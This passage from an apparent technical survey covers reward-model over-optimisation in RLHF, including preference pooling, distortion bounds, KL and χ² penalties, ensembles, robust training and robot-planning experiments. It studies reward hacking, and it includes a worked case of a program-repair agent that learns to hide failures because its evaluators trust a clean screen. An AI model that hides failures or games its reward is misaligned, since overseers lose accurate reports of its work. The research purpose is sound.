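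Both use the Bradley–Terry model, so a better choice model cannot explain the improvement. The main change was in the data. In a separate experiment, the researchers had the same annotators filter comparisons under three conditions and trained a reward model on each filtered set. The average benchmark score rose more when annotators had help noticing errors. It rose by 0.4 points over the starting model when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer required, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol and could check facts.

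### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose every rater is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 but their tastes differ. Response A is better than B by 3 points for 60% of them, and B is better by 10 points for the other 40%. The first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so the raters as a whole pick A 57% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices scores A 0.29 points above B, but B's average true reward is 2.2 points higher than A's (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3). So even though every rater fits the Boltzmann model, a policy that shifts from writing each response half the time to always writing A gains 0.14 points of learned reward and loses 1.1 points of average true reward.

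The error arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If a person's preference for B grows from 3 points to 10, the chance that they choose it rises only from 95% to almost 100%, so the pooled percentage barely reflects the extra 7 points. Asking each rater twice would at least show that the raters differ. Two random raters would agree on this pair only 51% of the time, whereas one rater asked twice would give the same answer 95% of the time.

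One-off comparisons from anonymous raters cannot be used to distinguish this case from one where everyone prefers A by 0.29 points. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that pairwise choices do not identify how preferences vary across raters, and that identifying this variation requires rankings of at least three responses. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on a mix of comparisons reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. They consider this too little studied to count as a main result.

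Choices alone also cannot settle the average, because they determine only β times the reward. They do not show whether the second group cares more or just chooses more carefully. If those raters preferred B by only 3 points but had a β of 3.3, they would make the same choices, and A would be better on average by 0.6 points. Calling the pooled fit wrong therefore requires an assumption about how to compare different people's rewards.

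### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) proves that with more than two responses, the pooled fit from standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it would win against each of the others.

When raters compare every pair equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit ranks responses by their average win rate. It adjusts each response's reward until the predicted average win rate equals the actual one, and a higher reward always gives a higher predicted average. The middle option came first in Xing's example because its win rates averaged 64%, against 60% for the best option.

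A third response can therefore reverse the order of the first two. Let A and B be worth 3 and 0 to the 60% group, and 0 and 10 to the 40% group. A new response C is worth −3 to the first group and 5 to the second. A still beats B 57% of the time, and it beats C 60% of the time. But B beats C 97% of the time, which raises B's average win rate to 70%, against 59% for A. Neither group's values for A and B have changed, but the fit now ranks B first.

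In this case, adding C makes the learned order match the order of average rewards. A different third response could reverse a correct order. The ranking therefore depends partly on which responses the developer included, even with unlimited data and raters who each follow the Boltzmann formula.

### How much average reward pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model and gives every response a reward between 0 and 1. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the learned policy.

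Distortion can be large even with only two responses. Suppose β is 10, 95.3% of raters value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and the other 4.7% value B at 1 and A at 0. The majority is almost indifferent and picks A only 52.5% of the time, but that is enough for A to win slightly more than half of all comparisons. A's average reward is about 0.0095, while B's is 0.047, so always choosing the winner yields about a fifth of the reward that B would give. For a large β, the worst-case ratio of the better response's average reward to the winner's is about β/2 with two responses.

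Gölz and colleagues prove that, with more responses, standard RLHF and DPO can lose a factor of about β, even with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. Under a KL limit, the loss can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. No method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below β/2.

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more accurate, because accurate choices show which response a person prefers but little about how strongly. It describes worst cases, constructed with extreme differences in how much people care. It does not estimate the loss in an ordinary set of ratings, where many people may want roughly the same thing.

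### Alternatives to a single score

Nash learning from human feedback compares policies directly instead of using a reward. Raheja and Pochhi describe its aim as finding a policy whose outputs people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the example of the three groups whose preferences form a cycle, this policy produces A, B and C equally often. In Xing's example, it always produces the best option, which wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others.

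Nash learning does not recover how much people care. In the case with the 60% and 40% groups, it also chooses A, because A wins 57% of comparisons. Even so, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about β/2 for large β. This is the best possible guarantee, and it also holds under a KL limit.

This guarantee concerns the loss from pooling, and does not show that Nash learning reduces over-optimisation of a model trained on limited data. A developer still has to train a network to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and a policy can exploit the network's errors on unusual outputs. Raheja and Pochhi report an algorithm that converges to the Nash policy, but convergence is not evidence about true reward if the predicted preferences are wrong.

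Other models allow cycles by dropping the requirement that each response have one score. One example is the mixture used by Chawla and colleagues, in which each ordering has its own rewards. So far, its benefit is that it predicts language models' choices better. The study did not optimise a policy against the mixture, so it offers no evidence about over-optimisation.

Distributional reward models give each response a range of possible scores. Suppose 60% of raters find a controversial response far better than the alternatives and the rest find it far worse. It then beats both a weak response and a strong one about 60% of the time, even if the strong response beats the weak one 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the two results involving the strong response would predict that the controversial response beats the weak one 97% of the time. A distributional model can account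 for all three results by giving the controversial response's scores a high variance.

A cautious developer can then score each response by a low percentile of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their distributional models were less likely to favour jailbroken responses, in which a user has tricked the chatbot into giving harmful help. This goes beyond a better fit to labels, because a policy should avoid such responses. But the test compared scores for existing responses and did not measure whether true reward still fell under hard optimisation.

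Distributional models do not always predict choices better than Bradley–Terry models. In the benchmarks that Liu, Zeng and colleagues compiled, QRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that estimates a distribution of scores, predicted 52.3% of human choices between chatbots, while a related Bradley–Terry model of the same size predicted 60.3%. However, these benchmarks use a single score for each response, so they don't measure how well a model identifies the responses that people disagree about.

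Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry model but corrected the labels, and they did test the resulting reward models under optimisation. On questions with checkable answers, best-of-n selection with these models kept improving as n grew, with one exception among eight models and five tasks. Each question had only 32 responses to choose from, which limits the KL divergence to 2.5 nats, well below the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached.

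They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model that began with an average score of 33.2 on four chatbot benchmarks. Training against their earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the score to 31.6, while training against the new one raised it to 40.9. With a second language model, both reward models produced gains, and the new one produced the larger gain. The benchmarks are only a proxy for true reward, and the experiment compared finished policies without measuring when further optimisation would begin to do harm. It still provides more direct evidence of a better outcome after optimisation than the studies of cyclic or distributional models do. Both reward models used the same choice model.

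## How optimisation turns reward errors into losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same language model against two reward models, and it improved with one but got worse with the other. The harm from an error in a learned reward depends on how far the optimiser shifts probability towards the outputs that the reward overrates. At this step, overrating an output by half a point has the same effect on the policy whether the error comes from missing data, a wrong model of human choice or a rater's honest mistake.

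### A bound on the loss

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives a limit on this harm for robots that plan by searching. The robot draws N possible plans, gives each a learned return (the learned reward added up over the plan) and shifts weight towards plans with high returns. Each plan starts with a weight of 1/N. The search multiplies plan i's weight by a factor wᵢ, and these factors average 1.

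Let eᵢ be plan i's learned return minus its true return, and let ē be the average error. The search raises the average learned return by some amount, the learned gain, and changes the average true return by another, the true gain. The difference between them is

learned gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1) × (eᵢ − ē),

where the average runs over all N plans. Subtracting ē changes nothing because wᵢ − 1 averages zero, so an error that is the same for every plan does no harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Therefore

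|learned gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans (the error spread), and s is the root mean square of wᵢ − 1 (the distance moved). No smaller bound holds in general, because the two sides are equal when the reward overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, wᵢ − 1.

If the search divides the weight equally among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). Suppose there are 256 plans, their learned returns follow a standard normal distribution and the error spread is 0.3. The top plan scores about 2.8. Choosing it gives s ≈ 16, so error could account for 4.8 points, and the guaranteed true gain is 2.8 − 4.8, or about −2.0. The top quarter of the plans score 1.27 on average. Choosing among them at random gives s = 1.73, and the guaranteed true gain is 1.27 − 0.52, or about +0.75.

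The learned return in this example is quite accurate. If its errors are uncorrelated with the true return, an error spread of 0.3 means the learned and true returns have a correlation of 0.95. Drawing more plans lowers the guarantee for the top plan, because the top score grows very slowly while the possible error grows roughly with √N. With 1,000 plans, the guarantee falls to −6.2.

These guarantees cover the worst case. The actual result can be close to it or far below it, as the two hypothetical reward models that scored outputs for best-of-n show. For n draws from a whole policy, s is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), or about 22 when n is 1,000. The noisy model had an error spread of 1, so error could have added up to 22 points to the winning score, but on average it added only 2.3. The model with a blind spot had an error spread of 0.47, so the limit was 10.6 points, and error added 9.5. The bound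 is nearly exact when the errors are concentrated in the outputs that the optimiser favours.

Bakshi and Bose also show that the search with the best guarantee gives weight only to plans above a threshold score, in proportion to how far above it they are. In the example with 256 plans, this search weights roughly the top fifth and guarantees a gain of about 0.97. A larger error spread lowers the threshold. Once the error spread equals the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search.

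### Robots that searched too hard

To measure the harm, Bakshi and Bose simulated robots that re-plan at every step. Each robot considers 256 plans of 20 steps, weights them by exp(learned return/λ) and executes the first action of the weighted average. A lower temperature λ means stronger optimisation. The plans are noisy variations on a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, which plays the same role as the starting policy in RLHF. In the main experiments the robots planned with the exact simulator, so mistakes about physics could not have caused their failures.

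Crowd workers supplied the labels for two tasks in which a simulated body runs or hops. For the robot-arm tasks, most labels came from a simulated Bradley–Terry rater whose labels matched the true ranking on 86 to 88% of pairs. The table gives the true return at λ = 3 (gentle search) and λ = 0.01 (hard search).

| Task and labels | Imitation policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
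|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search on the learned reward lowered the true return in every row. On the hopping task, harder search lowered the return even when it used the true reward, because the robot often fell over after the 20 steps it had planned. With 2,000 simulated labels, harder search instead raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but it still lowered the return on the plate task from 977 to 319. The simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model, so a wrong model of the rater cannot explain the losses with simulated labels. On another arm task, opening a window, harder search helped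 with every number of labels tested.

Bakshi and Bose provided the human labels themselves, judging pairs of clips without knowing the true returns. One of them labelled 300 pairs for the drawer task, answering "can't tell" for 18% and agreeing with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The resulting reward model predicted held-back choices with 97% accuracy, the highest of any they trained. With the gentlest search, the robot opened the drawer every time, but with hard search it failed to open it in all 20 runs. In recorded episodes, it pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Using 500 labels from both authors did no better.

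The problem seems to lie in the 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs under hard search. Removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they removed the 55 undecided pairs, the robot never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct. The robot has to choose between similar plans, so its learned reward must rank close pairs correctly. But human labels did better on the plate task, where 300 of them led to a return of 1,066 under hard search, against 499 for simulated labels on the same pairs.

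The drawer reward model with 500 simulated labels predicted 88% of choices in held-back pairs, but its scores for the robot's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. This low correlation matters because, when plans are weighted exponentially by learned return, searching harder raises the average true return of the chosen plans only while learned and true returns are positively correlated among the plans the search currently favours. The exact solution of KL-penalised training uses the same weights, so the same condition applies to language models.

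### Calibrating the search

Using the bound requires knowing the error spread. Bakshi and Bose estimate it by ranking 100 pairs of the robot's own plans and counting how often the reward model agrees. If learned and true returns are jointly normal, an agreement rate of c implies a correlation of sin(π(c − ½)). Agreement on 90% of pairs gives a correlation of 0.95, so the error spread is about 0.31 times the spread of the scores. At 75% agreement, it is 0.71 times. The robot then uses the search with the best guarantee for the estimated error spread.

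With pairs ranked by true return, this method succeeded in all 50 runs on the drawer task and all 50 on the plate task, each with 500 simulated labels. Its average returns were 840 and 959, compared with 611 and 351 for hard search on the same reward models, and 898 and 1,111 for the imitation policy without any search. The method therefore prevented large losses on these tasks but produced no gain. On the hopping task it produced a small gain, with a return of 539 against 502.

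A real developer would need a person to rank the pairs, and that person may share the reward model's mistakes. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Both authors had called about 70% of the pairs ties. Correcting for this raised the first author's result to 10 of 10 as well, so shared mistakes may not have caused the whole failure. But the method cannot detect shared mistakes, because it counts them as agreement.

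The evidence is limited to simulated tasks, small networks and two human labellers, and most of the averages are over only 10 or 20 runs. The bound does not depend on this evidence, because a one-line proof shows that it holds for any set of options and any errors.

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the usual KL penalty gives no protection when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

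Suppose that, under the starting policy, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy produces outputs with errors above 1,000 in one case in 100 and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. Errors that large average 1,500, so the learned reward rises by about 15 points, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. A second policy, which produces errors above 100,000 in one case in 10,000, also raises the learned reward by about 15 points, but with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. Both policies nearly always behave like the starting policy, so the true reward hardly changes unless the rare outputs are extremely good or bad.

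If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising the share of outputs with errors above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats. The KL penalty therefore works when making extreme outputs common requires a large divergence, and fails when the starting policy already produces them often enough. With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalised problem has no solution at any penalty weight τ, because the average of exp(learned reward/τ) is infinite.

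Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normal, and its scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with extremely high scores, but using the best example 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 points of learned reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The models are small by current standards, and a stronger search might find higher scores. Strictly, a reward model with a limited input length cannot have heavy tails, so the practical question is whether its scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

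Light tails alone do not make optimisation safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper bound, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They also give an example in which the two are not independent and this result fails. The true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and scores all others correctly. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet about one output in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, while only one in a billion has a true reward that high. Nearly all the top scorers therefore have a true reward between −1 and 1, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise the average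 true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues state that this average returns to 0, but it approaches 1, because outputs near the top of that range need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. If so, the tails of the error matter less in current systems than whether bad outputs tend to be overrated more than good ones.

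### Penalties based on χ²

The square of the distance s is called the χ² divergence, and it responds to rare outputs very differently from the KL divergence. The distance s rises from about 316 in the example with errors above 1,000 to about 3,160 in the example with errors above 100,000, although the KL divergence is 60 times smaller in the second example. This happens because χ² uses the square of the factor by which a policy has multiplied an output's probability, while KL uses its logarithm. A penalty on χ² therefore strongly discourages large increases in probability.

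A χ² penalty also weakens the effect of each error on the optimal policy. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, overrating an output by half a point multiplies its odds by about 148. Under a penalty of (τ/2) × χ², the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by (learned reward − c)/τ, or by zero if that is negative. The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. With the same τ, overrating a rare output by half a point adds only about 5 to this factor.

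*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to penalise χ² divergence, and provably limits over-optimisation. As with Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate, the guarantee holds even if the data cover only one good policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a good learned reward, or correlated proxy, as one that is correlated with the true reward under the starting policy. For standardised rewards with a correlation of r, the error spread in the bound is √(1 − r²), so the harm that optimisation can do depends on r and the χ² distance. They define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the starting policy had. In a traffic example, average speed is correlated with commuting time under typical human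 driving, but a policy that maximises speed can do worse than human drivers. This definition is narrower than over-optimisation, because a policy can lose some true reward after its peak and still be better than the starting policy.

The choice of penalty made less difference in the robot experiments than these theories might suggest. Bakshi and Bose replaced the exponential weights with those that a χ² penalty produces, keeping the temperature at 0.01. The return rose from 262 to 364 on the running task, fell from 356 to 303 on the hopping task, and hardly changed on the drawer and plate tasks. When they compared searches that had moved equally far, the two kinds of weights gave similar true returns. The χ² penalty seems to have helped mainly by making the search move less, which a developer can also achieve by raising the temperature.

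### Stopping early

A developer can also let optimisation run without a penalty and stop it before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that every policy is a point in space and every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. The directions for the learned and true rewards differ by some angle.

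If that angle is below 90°, moving in the direction of the learned reward also raises the true reward. But a policy cannot take an action with probability below zero, and when it reaches a limit like this, it has to turn and follow the boundary. If its new path is at an angle φ to the learned reward, and the true reward is at an angle of up to θ to the learned one, the path could be at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward. If this exceeds 90°, the true reward may fall.

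The learned reward rises along the path at a rate proportional to cos φ. Under the stopping rule, the developer therefore stops when this rate falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half the highest possible rate. This guarantees that the true reward, whatever it is, has not begun to fall, as long as the assumed θ is large enough.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them to produce learned rewards at various angles to the true one. In 19.3% of about 30,000 runs, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It usually stopped too soon because it is designed to prevent a drop in any true reward within the angle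 θ, and most of them would have kept rising.

The experiment gave the rule the correct angle. If the rule is given too small an angle, it may offer no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. This would have the same weakness as the calibrated search, because an expert who shares the raters' bias would make the angle look smaller than it is.

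### Ensembles

Unlike penalties and stopping rules, an ensemble changes the learned reward itself. It lowers the scores that look uncertain, so optimisation can continue where the reward is reliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. Both methods reduce the score of a response that only some of the models overrate.

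Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a fixed gold model to supply the labels and measure the true reward. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels at random. The gold score declined under hard optimisation with a single reward model, but it did not decline under best-of-n with either cautious ensemble, even at n = 12,500. The final gold score was about 30% higher with the ensembles than with a single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when 25% were reversed. Averaging the five scores did not prevent a decline with noisy labels, because one very high score can still raise the average.

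Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, a KL penalty alone prevented over-optimisation only at a weight 20 times larger, which clearly reduced performance.

An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree, and models fitted to the same labels share errors. In the robot experiments, the disagreement among five reward models was up to 2.8 times smaller than the true error spread. Scoring by the average minus one standard deviation raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801 with 500 simulated labels. It barely helped on the plate task or with the human labels, where the robot opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. Bakshi and Bose think the ensemble helped when the robot moved into situations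 the labels did not cover, where the models extrapolated differently.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

Distributionally robust training is an alternative to fitting several reward models. It treats the learned reward function as a rough estimate and trains the policy to do well under similar functions too. The usual version chooses the policy with the highest average reward under whichever plausible reward function is worst for it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They minimise the worst-case regret, which is the largest gap, across plausible reward functions, between the policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same function.

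Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by a total of 2 points. If the policy always writes the first response, the true reward could be as low as 1, because all 2 points of error may fall on that response. If it writes the first two equally often, the average true reward is at least 1.5. The usual method chooses this second policy because no other policy has a better worst case.

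Regret is largest when the reward model undervalues a response that the policy writes too rarely. If the policy always writes the first response and the second is really worth 4, the regret is 1. If it writes the two equally often and the first is really worth 5, the regret is 1.5. Writing the first response 75% of the time and the second 25% reduces the worst regret to its minimum, 0.75. This policy hedges less because it keeps more probability on the response that the reward model ranks first. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that, when the learned ranking is correct, minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as the usual method.

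During training, their method adds a bonus to promising responses that the policy rarely writes. The error it assumes grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. They tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model for training and a larger one as the evaluator. The largest gain in the evaluator's score was 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and 0.79 for the usual robust method.

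Two methods based on ensembles reached 0.94 and 1.00, so they did worse here than standard training with a single reward model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Coste and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared the highest scores during training, while Coste and colleagues compared final scores, after a single reward model had already caused a decline. An ensemble can prevent that late decline but also slow the early gain, so a developer who can recognise the peak and stop there needs an ensemble less.

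The regret method has a modest advantage but does not eliminate over-optimisation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet note that every method they tested can deteriorate when the policy drifts too far. They also used a stronger reward model to estimate the size of the errors and tune the settings. Developers with only human labels would need another source for this information.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

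New comparisons can correct a reward error as well as limit its effect. Gao and colleagues predicted that relabelling during training would help but did not test it. In a small test on the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 simulated labels, let the robot plan with it, and collected another 250 labels on what the robot did. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. When they combined the new labels with a cautious ensemble, the return rose to 975 and the robot opened the drawer in all 10 runs. This was above the imitation policy's 898 and about as good as hard search with 2,000 labels from the original data.

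Of the remedies tested on this task with 500 labels, only this combination beat the imitation policy. The labels were more useful because they covered situations the robot reached by exploiting the first reward model. But the simulated rater was as reliable in these new situations as in the old ones, and people may not be. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and converge on shared blind spots, so repeated labelling may stabilise an error instead of removing it.

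### A bias that every label shares

The labels for the agent that repairs programs all contain the same mistake, which the remedies do not reliably correct. The evaluators trust a clean screen, so the reward model scores a hidden error 0.8 points above an honest report of failure. Collecting more labels from evaluators with the same belief leaves this gap unchanged. An ensemble of five reward models fitted to these labels does not reveal the mistake, because all five agree on the gap. A pessimistic estimate also ranks the hidden error higher once there are enough labels to make the statistical uncertainty small.

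Robust training can reduce the effect of the mistake if the developer allows for a large enough error. With a total allowance of 2 points, an agent trained with the regret method would hide failures 70% of the time instead of always. A larger allowance would bring this closer to 50%, but the agent would not prefer honest reports however large the allowance, because the method still relies on the learned ranking.

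A KL penalty can keep hidden failures rare if the starting policy seldom hides them. Suppose hidden failures start at a 1% share and score 0.8 points higher under the learned reward. Keeping their share to 2% requires a penalty weight τ of about 1.14, but that weight would also keep a real improvement with the same starting share and score advantage to 2%. At τ = 0.1, both would reach 97%. The penalty treats the two alike because, for a given τ, its effect depends only on the learned reward and the starting policy.

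Too little data is therefore an easier problem than a bias the evaluators share. Developers can collect more labels, use ensembles and pessimistic estimates to find where data is lacking, and limit optimisation in the meantime to protect the policy. Limiting optimisation also reduces the loss from a shared bias, but only by giving up some of the gain, and developers cannot tell from the labels how strict the limits should be. Correcting the bias requires information that does not depend on the same mistake, such as an inspection of the repaired program or a model of what the evaluators wrongly believe.
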